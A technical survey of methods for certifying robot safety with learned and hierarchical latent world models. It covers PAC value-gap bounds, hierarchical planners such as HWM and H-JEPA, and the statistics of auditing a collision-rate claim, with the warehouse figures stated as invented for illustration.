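Let V(s) be the policy's value in the real room and V̄(φ(s)) its value in the latent model. Write G for the average gap between them over the states that the policy visits. After one step, the two models may disagree about the next latent state, which changes the value by at most L on average, because values lie between 0 and 1. There may also be a gap from the next state onwards, and that gap again averages G. Both effects come one step later, so the discount shrinks them:

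G ≤ γ(L + G), which rearranges to G ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

A claim about a trip needs a bound at the start of the trip, and an average doesn't provide one. Delgrange and colleagues assume that every episode ends in a reset state, from which the next episode begins. If episodes last n steps on average, the robot spends 1/n of its time in the reset state, so the gap there can't be more than n times the average. This gives their Theorem 1, in which the two values are those at the start of an episode:

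|V_start − V̄_start| ≤ nL / (1 − γ).

The argument also requires the encoder to preserve the labels exactly, so that a state is a collision if and only if its latent state is one. If the encoder mapped even one collision to a harmless latent state, the theorem wouldn't apply. Copying the collision label directly into the latent state avoids relying on the network to preserve it.

### Estimating the loss from samples

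To estimate L without knowing the real probabilities, Delgrange and colleagues run the simulator and record the probability the latent model gave to each transition that occurred. The estimate L̂ is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, implies that L is below L̂ + ε with confidence 1 − δ after ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) independent transitions. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is 14,979 transitions, which isn't many for a simulator.

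Theorem 2 turns this into a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound on the value gap. The bound is computed from samples and holds with a stated confidence. It uses L̂ in place of L, and an episode length that is also estimated from simulation.

The estimate L̂ can be far above the true loss L. Suppose a step succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips with probability 0.1, and the latent model gives exactly those probabilities. Its true loss is 0, but the average probability it assigns to the actual outcome is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so L̂ is about 0.18. With four equally likely outcomes, L̂ is 0.75 even for a perfect model. This gap is explicit in the proof of the estimate, which bounds L by a larger quantity that can be measured from samples.

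Overstating the loss errs on the safe side, but it also means that more training can't bring L̂ close to 0 in a room where forklifts move at random, unless the encoder merges the different outcomes into one latent state. A sharper estimate would need a simulator that can return to the same state many times, to compare the frequencies of the outcomes with the model's probabilities.

### Training the model and the policy together

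The latent models come from a method that Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez introduced in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023). The method was originally meant to distil a trained policy by replacing a large neural network with a simpler policy on a finite model that a checker can analyse. An earlier version, based on variational autoencoders, needed a large number of training steps and careful tuning of many settings.

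The newer method compares distributions by their Wasserstein distance, the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability. As in some image generators, critic networks learn to detect differences between two sources of transitions, while the encoder and latent model learn to remove them. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* reports that this method distills policies up to 10 times faster than the earlier version, and that the distilled policies could match the originals and sometimes did better.

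The 2025 procedure skips the distillation step. It alternates between improving the latent model and improving the policy with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The policy learns on the latent states from the beginning. Training this way can be unstable because the encoder keeps changing what each latent state means. The procedure therefore calculates its training targets with a separate copy of the encoder that it updates only periodically.

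### Why the planner has to remember the entry door

The best exit can depend on which door the robot entered through. Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the policy for the right-hand exit leads the robot into danger if it came in through one entrance but is the best choice if it came in through the other.

They prove that an optimal planner only needs to remember the entry door, as long as the room policies are fixed. The coarse model therefore has one state for each doorway and direction, like the warehouse's 34 doorway states. When the planner chooses an exit, the model moves to the next doorway with a probability equal to the chosen policy's average value from that entrance. With the remaining probability, it moves to a failure state. The planner's value is the same in this small model as in the full one, so the computation needed for planning depends on the size of the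 map, not the size of the rooms. In practice the true room values are unknown, so the algorithm uses the values from the latent models instead.

These "probabilities" include the discount, so both delay and the risk of failure lower them, as with the exit values of realizable abstractions. With γ = 0.99, a crossing that always succeeds after 23 steps has a value of 0.79, and the coarse model assigns the remaining 0.21 to the failure state even though the crossing never fails.

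The equality also depends on the model drawing the robot's entry state at each door from a fixed distribution, regardless of what was happening when the robot left the previous room. This is one way to deal with the entry-state problem, but the assumption rules out cases where the robot turns straight back with a forklift close behind it. In the experiments, some moving obstacles chase the agent from room to room, so the assumption probably doesn't hold exactly there either.

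### From single rooms to the whole building

Training takes place in each room separately, with the robot starting from random entry positions. As with RARL, the finished controller may bring the robot into states that differ from those in training, so a small training loss could in principle be irrelevant to that controller.

Theorem 5 gives conditions under which the room losses still count. If n is now the average length of an episode in the whole building, the gap between the real and predicted values is at most

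n(L_entry + K · L_rooms) / (1 − γ).

L_entry is the distance between the real entry distributions and their learned versions. L_rooms is the average room loss, weighted by how often the controller uses each room and exit, and K is a constant. The theorem also assumes that any state the robot keeps returning to under the finished controller is one it also kept returning to in training. To satisfy this coverage assumption, the designer has to start training from a wide enough range of positions.

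The theorem says only that some K exists. An appendix gives a formula for the case where the possible entry states are the same in training and in use. It takes the largest ratio between an entry state's probability in training and in use, whichever way round is greater, and raises it to the power of the number of states. If no probability differs by more than 1%, a single warehouse room with 160,000 states gives 1.01^160,000, or about 10^691. (The formula then divides by the share of steps that keep the robot inside the room, which makes little difference for long crossings.)

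A much smaller K may be valid. The proof also works with the largest ratio between how often the robot visits a state in use and in training, but this requires bounding the ratio for every state. Whatever the value of K, the theorem shows that the gap shrinks to 0 if the room losses and the entry loss do. This justifies training rooms independently, but it doesn't determine how small the losses have to be.

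### Results in the grid world and ViZDoom

The first test environment is a grid world whose rooms measure 20 by 20 cells, with walls, power-ups and adversaries that patrol, chase the agent or move at random. The second environment has eight rooms and is built in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game *Doom*. The agent sees a 60 by 45 pixel image along with its own speed, angle and health, and new enemies appear roughly every 60 steps.

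Delgrange and colleagues trained only four policies in each environment, one per direction, and used them in every room. They then added rooms and adversaries without retraining. A single DQN trained on the whole nine-room grid struggled to learn the task, even though it had three lives and the room policies trained with one.

In the table, the success rate is the undiscounted share of runs that reached the goal. The other two values are discounted at 0.99.

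| Environment | Adversaries | Lives | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms | 11 | 1 | 0.547 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms | 11 | 3 | 0.700 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 23 | 3 | 0.493 | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 23 | 5 | 0.567 | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| Grid, 49 rooms | 47 | 7 | 0.027 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |
| ViZDoom, 8 rooms | 8 | – | 0.893 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
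| ViZDoom, 8 rooms | 14 | – | 0.780 | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| ViZDoom, 8 rooms | 20 | – | 0.393 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The ViZDoom predictions are within 4% of the observed values with 8 or 14 initial adversaries, but about 26% too high with 20. Policies that had never been trained for 20 adversaries still reached the goal in 39% of runs.

The grid-world predictions are all too high, which is dangerous for a safety claim. The prediction is 43 times the observed value for nine rooms and three lives, and about 760 times the observed value for 49 rooms. Delgrange and colleagues describe the grid predictions as consistent with the observations because each lies between the success rate and the observed value. This is a weak test, since almost any prediction would fall between a success rate of 0.700 and a discounted value of 0.010.

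Much of the error seems to be about how long trips take. Dividing 0.010 by 0.700 gives 0.014, the discount for a trip of about 420 steps. A predicted value of 0.434 corresponds to a trip of 83 steps if success is certain, and fewer if it isn't, so the latent model appears to predict trips at least five times as fast as the real ones. An error about speed may be less serious than an error about collisions, but the paper reports no undiscounted prediction, so we can't tell from these figures whether the predicted danger is also wrong.

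### A sound theorem with an uninformative number

The measured losses below each have a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence. At a discount of 0.99, each bound on the average gap G is 99 times the loss.

| Exit direction | Loss, grid world | Bound on average gap | Loss, ViZDoom | Bound on average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.504 | 49.9 | 0.320 | 31.7 |
| Left | 0.778 | 77.0 | 0.449 | 44.4 |
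| Up | 0.496 | 49.1 | 0.379 | 37.6 |
| Down | 0.481 | 47.6 | 0.481 | 47.6 |

Two values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 31.7 excludes nothing. The bound from the start of an episode is even looser. For the smallest loss, it is at least 32, and for episodes of 23 steps it is 736. The theorem is still true, but at these losses its bounds would also hold for a latent model that had learned nothing useful.

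To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 over 23-step episodes, L would have to be below about 0.00004. Showing this with Hoeffding's inequality would take roughly 800 million transitions, even if the latent model predicted every one with certainty. In a room with forklifts, their unpredictable movement alone would keep L̂ far above that level.

Delgrange and colleagues use their losses to compare models, without converting them into value gaps, and point out that ViZDoom has both the lower losses and the closer predictions. That is some evidence that the loss measures something relevant, but not strong evidence, because the loss for the downward exit is practically the same in both environments, and a lower L̂ may also mean that the latent transitions are less random. One stated aim of the experiments was to show that the theoretical bounds predict the observed behaviour well, but a bound above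 30 doesn't predict it well, because it is consistent with both the close match in ViZDoom and the large errors in the grid world.

The bound is so loose because it assumes that every wrong prediction could eliminate the entire value. If the loss were 0.32 in every state, the latent model and the simulator could have diverged with probability 0.9 after six steps. Most such errors probably don't matter. If the model misplaces a forklift by one cell on the far side of the room, the robot may still leave by the right door at the right time.

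Plain testing gives a more useful number here. The reported averages and spreads are consistent with five batches of 30 runs, so the success rate of 0.893 would mean 134 successes in 150 runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate is at least about 0.84 with 95% confidence. But this figure applies only to one controller on one map, and a new map would need new tests. A tighter version of the theorem would be useful because room losses are supposed to carry over to new maps.

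### Learning and verifying a model at the same time

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, acknowledges that current estimators of abstraction error are "conservative and often static". They assume that the data come from a fixed distribution or that the agent has explored everything, but a learning agent keeps changing where it goes. The paper, a research agenda without experiments, proposes that agents build "foundation world models", which are lasting models made of reusable parts, each with its own measure of reliability.

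The most direct response to the weak bounds is to estimate the error locally and keep updating it. Suppose an agent trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the agent has never seen the forklifts that use it. An average loss would barely reflect the mistake, because the agent has rarely been there. A local estimate could mark the route as uncertified until the agent has more data. Delgrange also wants to use these estimates to limit how far ahead the agent plans. With a loss of 0.32 per step, an agent that tolerated a 10% chance of divergence couldn't plan even one step ahead, so this idea too needs much tighter estimates.

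Verification would also take place during training. Delgrange would start from safe policy improvement, which keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it can certify an improvement under all of them. So far, this method needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to general state spaces. The rewards would come from a formal specification, such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions". Since learning is intractable for LTL in general, Delgrange recommends a discounted logic for which an agent can learn with PAC guarantees.

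For unfamiliar situations, the agenda adds a large language model (LLM). For example, if the robot finds a corridor blocked, the LLM revises the task specification and writes a new world model as a small program in a modelling language such as PRISM's. A model checker such as Storm tests the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, which the LLM uses to correct its work. The robot then acts on the result, collects new observations and repeats the process.

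The checker can establish that the program satisfies the specification, but not that the program describes the building, so a program that leaves out the forklifts passes every collision check. Delgrange suggests using the checker's verdicts as a reward for training the LLM, which could encourage this kind of omission unless the reward also depends on how well the program fits the observations. Among the open problems, he lists inconsistent programs, slow verification and errors that grow as the abstraction or specification drifts.

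## Hierarchical latent world models built for planning

Delgrange and colleagues kept their latent models small enough for a model checker. Most researchers who build hierarchical world models want to let a robot plan further ahead, and they don't design their models for verification. These systems improved a lot in 2026, but they still lack most of what a safety proof needs.

Two earlier systems learned a hierarchy from images. In Director (2022), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, an upper level chose goals for a lower-level policy. In THICK (2024), by Christian Gumbsch and colleagues, the length of the upper-level steps adapted to the data, and the lower level's targets were subgoals in latent space. According to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), both relied on reinforcement learning for particular tasks, so neither could plan for a new task without more training.

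### Subgoals from a long-horizon model

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* introduced a system called HWM in April. HWM needs no rewards because it learns only to predict. An encoder turns each camera image into a latent state, and a short-horizon model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The user gives the goal as an image. An ordinary "flat" planner searches for the actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to the encoded goal. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and plans again.

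This often fails on long tasks, because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. It can also fail on short tasks if the robot first has to move away from its goal. An arm that has to put a cup on a stand must reach for the cup first, but the search tends to get stuck on actions that take the arm straight to the stand.

HWM adds a long-horizon model in the same latent space. To train it, the researchers

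1. pick a few waypoints along a recorded run;
2. compress the actions between neighbouring waypoints into a short vector, called a macro-action;
3. train the model to predict the latent state at the next waypoint from the macro-action and the waypoints so far.

For the robot arm, the waypoints come from excerpts of up to 4 seconds, and each macro-action consists of four numbers. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that end near the goal, and the first waypoint it predicts becomes the subgoal for the short-horizon planner. Both planners replan as new images arrive. In most experiments, both use the cross-entropy method, which samples many candidate plans, keeps the best few and samples again near those.

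The largest gain in simulation was on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. With start and goal 75 steps apart, the flat planner succeeded in 17% of trials and HWM in 61%. HWM could beat the flat planner with a third of the computation per planning step. Model size doesn't explain the gain, since a flat model slightly larger than HWM succeeded in only 15% of trials. The paper gives no error bars for Push-T or for its maze task. It reports a rise from 44% to 83% in the hardest mazes, but the flat planner reaches 63% in a second comparison in the same paper, which would roughly halve the gain.

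On a real robot arm, the flat planner never picked up an object and put it in place. HWM succeeded in 35 of 50 trials with a cup and 30 of 50 with a box. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 82% for the cup, but this treats the 50 trials as independent. They were five repeats of ten start-and-goal pairs, and on most pairs HWM always succeeded or always failed. The evidence is closer to 7 successes in 10 independent trials, which gives an interval of about 35% to 93%.

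When the researchers gave the flat planner an image of the grasp as a subgoal, it succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The short-horizon model therefore predicted well enough for most of these tasks, and the flat planner had failed because it lacked a good intermediate target.

### A separate latent space for each level

An upper level that shares a latent space with the lower one has to match every detail of its goal, including details that don't matter for the task. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) gives each level its own latent space. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by predicting latent states instead of pixels. In H-JEPA, each upper encoder takes the latent states of the level below as input, and in the simulated tasks each upper-level step covers twice as much time as a step one level down. All levels train together. An extra term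 in the training objective stops the encoders from mapping every image to the same point, which would make prediction trivial.

Planning starts at the top level, and each level passes its first predicted state down as a subgoal. The lower planner can't compare its latent states with that subgoal directly, so it runs its predictions through the upper level's encoder first.

Prediction errors also train the encoders, so each level tends to keep the information it can predict over its own time step and drop the rest. In Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, the upper levels keep the robot's position but lose much of the information about its leg pose.

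The table shows success rates in percent. Each is an average over three trained models on the same 50 tasks, with its standard error.

| Task | Flat | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual AntMaze | 18.0 ± 3.5 | 39.3 ± 3.7 | 73.3 ± 3.5 | 63.3 ± 7.7 |
| Four rooms with a distractor | 40.7 ± 6.8 | 81.3 ± 6.7 | 96.0 ± 1.1 | 80.0 ± 4.0 |
| Picking up a cube | 32.0 ± 6.1 | 47.3 ± 2.7 | 60.0 ± 5.0 | 55.3 ± 4.4 |
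| Push-T | 40.0 ± 2.3 | 45.3 ± 1.3 | 17.3 ± 3.5 | 0.7 ± 0.7 |

On AntMaze, the three-level planner also used less computation than the flat one. To measure how much the separate latent spaces contribute, Zhang and colleagues built a version of HWM with the same data, code and number of levels as H-JEPA. With three levels, H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as HWM on AntMaze, but the two did about equally well on Push-T and in the four rooms.

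More levels don't always help. A training example for a deep hierarchy needs a long stretch of recording, and the Push-T recordings are short. The three-level model had 58% as many training examples per pass through the data as the flat model, and the four-level model had 14%. Zhang and colleagues think this shortage probably caused the collapse on Push-T.

### Subgoals the lower level can't use

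*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, July 2026) added an upper level like HWM's to LeWorldModel (LeWM), the flat model that H-JEPA also builds on, and left LeWM itself unchanged. With an ordinary search over macro-actions, the hierarchy did worse than LeWM alone at every distance on Push-T.

To find out why, they tested the two levels separately, with the start and goal 50 steps apart. With subgoals taken from a recording of a successful run, the robot succeeded in 73.3% of trials, so the lower level could usually follow a good subgoal.

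The problem was that the search chose macro-actions that the upper level predicted would end almost exactly at the goal, but whose first waypoint was a poor target. The lower level receives only that waypoint before the next replanning. With the macro-actions from the recording, the upper level predicted the first waypoint with a mean squared error of 0.081 and the second with 0.216. With the macro-actions from the search, the errors were 0.347 and 0.011.

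These hierarchies lack what planning researchers call the downward refinement property, which means that an abstract plan may have no detailed plan that carries it out. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports the same problem on the robot arm. With macro-actions of four or more numbers, the upper planner usually found a valid route, but some of its subgoals needed moves that the lower planner couldn't find. Four numbers worked best, because macro-actions with more numbers led to subgoals that were harder to reach.

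Caselli and colleagues fixed part of the problem by keeping the search close to macro-actions that occur in the training data. They also tried a "staged" version, which plans all subgoals once at the start and works through them on a fixed schedule. The table gives Push-T success rates in percent. The first two rows come from the HWM paper, and the others are averages over three seeds with standard deviations.

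| Planner | 25 steps apart | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, flat | 84 | 55 | 17 |
| DINO-WM with HWM | 89 | 78 | 61 |
| LeWM, flat | 94.0 ± 2.0 | 52.7 ± 5.0 | 18.0 ± 2.0 |
| LeWM with hierarchy, free search | 89.3 ± 4.1 | 38.7 ± 9.0 | 15.3 ± 3.8 |
| Search near the training data | 88.7 ± 4.1 | 48.7 ± 3.8 | 32.7 ± 3.8 |
| The same, staged | 70.7 ± 5.2 | 64.0 ± 3.3 | 22.0 ± 3.3 |

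At 25 steps, the flat planner does about as well as any hierarchy. At 50 steps, the LeWM hierarchy beats the flat planner only when staged, and at 75 steps replanning works better than staging. The comparison is slightly biased towards the hierarchies at 50 and 75 steps, because each figure is the best result from several planner settings. Caselli and colleagues list eight settings for each kind of hierarchical search but only three for the flat planner.

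The results on their cube task were less clear. Hierarchy made little difference at 25 and 50 steps. At 75 steps it raised success from 53.3% to 69.3%, but the free search reached 66.7%, so staying near the training data hardly mattered there. Caselli and colleagues also note that HWM used a larger model on Push-T, and they don't claim that hierarchy is limited in general.

### What a proof would need

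A model checker needs a finite set of states, and a certificate needs a bounded region that a program can cover. LeWM's latent state is a vector of 192 real numbers. Even splitting each number's range in two would give 2^192 cells, or about 6 × 10^57. The latent models of Delgrange and colleagues had at most 16,384 states.

The actions are easier to restrict. HWM limits each number in a macro-action to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of recent training values, so the set of possible macro-actions is bounded. Caselli and colleagues also trained a version with only 128 possible macro-actions. It succeeded in 34% of Push-T trials at 75 steps, compared with 20% for the continuous version, and the two performed about equally well at 50 steps. These are single results without error bars, but they suggest that a finite set of macro-actions needn't make planning worse.

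None of these systems has a proven relation between its levels. Training brings the upper level's predictions close to the encoded waypoints only on average over recorded runs. A simulation relation would have to hold for every state from which the upper level might issue a subgoal and every macro-action it might choose. An approximate relation would also need a margin in metres, but these systems measure closeness in latent space. In one AntMaze model, distance to a chosen state in the lowest level's latent space was nearly constant except close to that state, so it was a poor measure of distance in the maze.

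The subgoals aren't quite options either, because the planner can replace a subgoal before the robot reaches it. On the arm, both levels replan at every step, so no exit region marks where one option stops and the next begins. Without exit regions, we can't multiply success probabilities along a route.

The planners have no labels for unsafe states. They minimise the distance to a goal image, with no term for collisions. A designer could add one, but the upper levels of H-JEPA may have discarded the information it needs. In the four-room task, a second dot wanders independently and sometimes jumps to a random place. The upper levels keep the agent's position but lose much of the information about the other dot.

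In the warehouse, the model could discard a forklift for the same reason it discarded the dot, since the training objective doesn't distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones like the dot. The dot's jumps do make it harder to predict than most forklifts. But if the states with and without a forklift in the robot's path have the same upper latent state, neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is correct for both. Marking every doubtful latent state as unsafe would be sound, but it might bar the robot from most of the building.

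The lower level can lose important information too. When Zhang and colleagues trained on real robot videos with changing backgrounds, the encoder kept the background and dropped the moving robot until they added a loss term that made it predict the robot's actions.

The last requirement is an error bound that holds outside the training data. The papers on these systems report average losses and success rates, but no PAC bound. The systems also predict a single latent vector instead of a distribution. If a forklift turns left half the time and right half the time, the best single prediction under squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which may match neither. The transition loss from the previous section would be of little use here, because the total variation distance between a single point and a continuous distribution is always 1.

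A hierarchy's performance can depend heavily on its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-level AntMaze model with exploratory runs for the lower level and goal-directed runs for the upper one, and it succeeded 67% of the time. When they swapped the data between the levels, success fell to 2%. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set.

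A verifier could still use these models to suggest routes for a method like FaSTrack, which accepts learned planners. The verifier could decode the learned subgoals into positions, check the route against the sensed obstacles and have a controller with a proven margin follow it. A bad subgoal would then delay the robot or leave it without a route, but it wouldn't affect the safety proof.

### Why task success is not evidence of sound transfer

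A robot can succeed with a badly wrong upper model because it replans as new images arrive and corrects many errors along the way. An upper model that predicts a path through a wall may still steer the robot in a useful direction, but a proof about that model would be about a path the robot can't take.

An average success rate also doesn't show how likely success is from the worst starting states. In the robot-arm experiment, two of the ten start-and-goal pairs failed in every trial with both objects. The average success rate with the cup was 70%, but an option that could begin from either of those starts would have no useful lower bound on its success probability.

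Success rates also don't record what else happened during a trial. In the HWM paper's drawer tests, the robot broke the drawer while running Octo, one of the baselines, so the researchers couldn't test two other baselines on it. Octo's 43% success rate on the drawer tasks doesn't show this damage.

### Certifying one transition at a time

A more promising approach is to certify only the parts of a world model that a plan depends on. In *World Models in Pieces* (June 2026), Lu, Wu and colleagues show how to recover an agent's implicit estimate of a transition probability from the choices it makes when given goals. Earlier work had done this for agents that are competent at every goal up to some length. Lu and colleagues prove that if a policy depends only on the current state and goal and isn't optimal, no fixed bound below 1 on its failure rate can hold for goals of every length. They therefore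 test one transition at a time.

Suppose that pushing a door opens it with probability p, and the agent has n attempts. The tester lets it choose between two goals, opening the door exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times, and the agent's first action reveals its choice. As r increases, the smaller number becomes the more likely outcome once (r + 1)/(n + 1) is greater than p, so a good agent then switches from the larger number to the smaller one. With p = 0.87 and n = 9, it switches at r = 8. The tester estimates p as (r + 0.5)/(n + 1), which is 0.85.

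If the agent's success probability on each test goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, with δ below 0.5, the error for a certified transition is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

For n = 50, δ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, this is about 0.024. The bound doesn't depend on how accurately the agent models the rest of the world, so a tester could concentrate on the doorways a route uses. Lu and colleagues also prove that any model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must have non-trivial error outside the certified transitions.

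Bounding the probability of a rare event takes a very long test. Even with a perfect agent, the lowest interval the test can identify is 0 to 1/(n + 1), so showing that a collision has a probability of at most 0.001 takes goals with n = 999 attempts. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty. An irreversible crash breaks this assumption, although a simulator that resets after each crash might restore it.

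The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and issues a certificate only if that value lies in the interval implied by the agent's choices. It can therefore check an agent's knowledge of a known environment, but certifying a model of an unknown one would require measuring the probability first. The theory covers finite sets of states and actions, and the agent has to understand goals such as "exactly eight times". HWM and H-JEPA have continuous latent states and take images as goals, so the test doesn't apply to them in their current form.

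### Learning options and an abstract model together

AgentOWL, the system in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to providing a model that a verifier could read. It describes an abstract state as a list of true-or-false facts, one for each goal it is given, such as "the player is on the left platform". Twenty facts give 2^20, or about a million, abstract states, which a model checker can handle.

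For each option, AgentOWL learns an abstract model of how likely each fact is to be true when the option ends. A large language model writes this model as short Python programs, which AgentOWL weights by how well they fit the data. When no existing option for a goal is good enough, the language model suggests an intermediate step the agent can already achieve, and AgentOWL adds an option that starts from there. The abstract model guides exploration early in training, and its influence then shrinks to zero so that its errors don't limit the final policy. On three Atari games and a simulated block-stacking task, AgentOWL learned more skills from less data than the methods it was compared with.

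In principle, a designer could add "has collided" to the list of facts to give the verifier its missing label. But AgentOWL starts with a strong bias toward programs in which an option changes only its own goal's fact. This bias makes sense for learning from little data, but it is dangerous for safety because the model would tend to predict that an option never causes a collision until the data showed otherwise.

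Predicting a sequence of options raises the entry-state problem again. The model needs the full state to predict what an option will do, but it predicts only abstract facts about the state where the previous option ends. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore sample full states that match those facts. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, since the real state also depends on where the previous option began. The method is exact only if the abstract facts are enough to predict the effects of every option.

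The learned options are also far less reliable than a safety claim requires. AgentOWL counts an option as mastered once it succeeds in more than half of its last 100 runs. A sequence of six such options might succeed less than 2% of the time. Raising the threshold wouldn't be enough, because each of the six would need to succeed about 99% of the time for an overall guarantee of 95%, and 100 runs are too few to show that.

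## Auditing a two-level safety claim with numbers

Suppose the warehouse team tells an outside reviewer that at most 1% of deliveries end in a collision. The team has a bound for each option and adds these bounds along the route. The warehouse figures in this section are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. To keep the sums short, the delivery bay is now just inside the last room, so the fifth doorway crossing completes the trip.

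### The budget

The route takes five options of at most 40 steps each. According to the team, each option causes a collision with probability at most 0.002 from any entry state. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the risk for the whole trip is at most 5 × 0.002 = 0.01. The composition rule gives almost the same figure, 1 − 0.998^5 = 0.00996. The 0.01 bound already equals the claimed 1% limit, so adding any risk the team has left out would push the bound over that limit.

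One such risk is that the robot leaves a room by the wrong door. In this building, each wrong exit that takes it further from the bay adds two crossings. Suppose the controller abandons a delivery after eight options. A delivery with two such exits would need nine options, so it can use all eight, and the bound rises to 8 × 0.002 = 0.016.

A team that can also bound the frequency of wrong exits may multiply 0.002 by the expected number of options instead of the maximum. If each option ends at a wrong exit at most 5% of the time, at least 77% of deliveries have none in the first five options. The expected number of options is then at most 5.68, and the bound is 0.0114, which is still above 1%. To guarantee at most 1% with eight options, the team would need a bound of 0.00125 per option.

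The reviewer also has to ask what happens at step 41, after the robot reaches its step limit. A robot that stops in the middle of a room hasn't collided, but a forklift can still hit it while it waits. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for testing policies without access to their code, counts an episode as a failure if it misses the goal or breaks the safety limit. On a simulated driving task, one policy broke the safety limit in 3.7% of 10,000 episodes, but its combined failure rate was 13.7%. The warehouse team can also count unfinished crossings as failures, or separately bound the risk of a collision while the robot waits.

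### What a series of clean runs proves

If the figure of 0.002 comes from a certificate, it holds for every entry state, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. If it comes from tests, the reviewer needs to know how many runs there were.

Suppose an option has a collision probability of p. The chance of n independent runs without a collision is (1 − p)^n. Zero-failure testing makes n large enough that a clean result would be unlikely if p were too high. For a required confidence c, the number of runs is

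n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use this formula to choose the size of tests for age-estimation software. With p = 0.002 and c = 0.99, it gives 2,301 runs.

That is enough for one option. If the team tests all 34 crossing options this way, each bound has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 34%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 1% among the options.

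| Result wanted, at 99% confidence | Runs per option |
|---|---|
| 0.002 for one option, no collisions seen | 2,301 |
| 0.002 for one option, one collision seen | 3,317 |
| 0.002 for all five options on the route, no collisions seen | 3,105 |
| 0.002 for all 34 options, no collisions seen | 4,062 |

The correction can change whether a policy passes. GS and colleagues tested one policy under 12 conditions and required a failure rate of at most 5%. In the condition with no added noise or delay, it failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes. The corrected upper bound was 5.13%, so they rejected the policy.

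The team has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose it plans 2,301 runs, sees one collision and then adds 1,016 to reach the 3,317 in the table. An option with a collision probability of exactly 0.002 now has a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 1% to 1.6%. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs as long as certification remains feasible, but their bound assumes a fixed number of runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses bounds that stay valid however often the tester checks the results. These bounds require somewhat more runs.

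Changes to the robot cause a similar problem. If the team retrains an option after a collision, the count for that option restarts from zero. Similarly, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that a statistical bound calibrated under one control policy isn't directly valid for the next, because the new policy produces different runs. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues choose their software's age threshold after the test, and warn that this can make the system look more reliable than it is. A team that tries several driving speeds and reports the fastest one without a collision makes the same mistake.

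The formula also requires independent runs. For every episode, GS and colleagues reset the simulator completely and draw a new starting state and new noise. Suppose the warehouse simulator has only 23 recorded forklift schedules and replays each about 100 times. If every run with the same schedule ends the same way, the team has 23 independent results instead of 2,301. The bound after N clean runs is 1 − 0.01^(1/N), or 0.18 for N = 23.

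More clean runs don't always remove doubts about independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) considers a cautious assessor who sees only clean runs. As the runs accumulate, the assessor's confidence in the bound tends to either 1 or 0, depending on their initial doubts. Confidence can fall because a long series of successes may also mean that the system tends to repeat its last result.

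### Entry states that the tests rarely sampled

The team claimed a collision probability of 0.002 "from any entry state", but its 2,301 runs started from random entry states, so they support only a claim about the average. If the tests place the forklift in each of the room's 400 cells equally often, the average could be 0.002 even if the collision probability were 0.8 from one cell and zero from the others.

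The sum over the route doesn't actually require a bound for every state. An average is enough if the test entries have the same distribution as the entries in real deliveries. Let μ(s) be the probability of entry state s in the tests, ν(s) its probability in use and c(s) the chance of a collision from s. If no state is more than five times as likely in use as in the tests, then

Σ ν(s)c(s) ≤ 5 · Σ μ(s)c(s) ≤ 5 × 0.002 = 0.01.

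Each option can now use up the whole 1% by itself, and the bound for five options is 0.05.

The real average collision probability could easily be 5 times the average in the tests. Suppose all the danger comes from the 20 cells nearest the door. The forklift is there in 5% of the tests, so an average of 0.002 allows a collision probability of 0.04 from those cells. If forklifts and robots tend to be busy at the same times, the forklift may be near the door in 25% of real entries, which makes the real average 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. To allow for this factor of 5 by testing more, the team would have to show an average of 0.0004, which takes 11,511 collision-free runs for a single option. No such factor is large enough to cover a state that never occurs in the tests.

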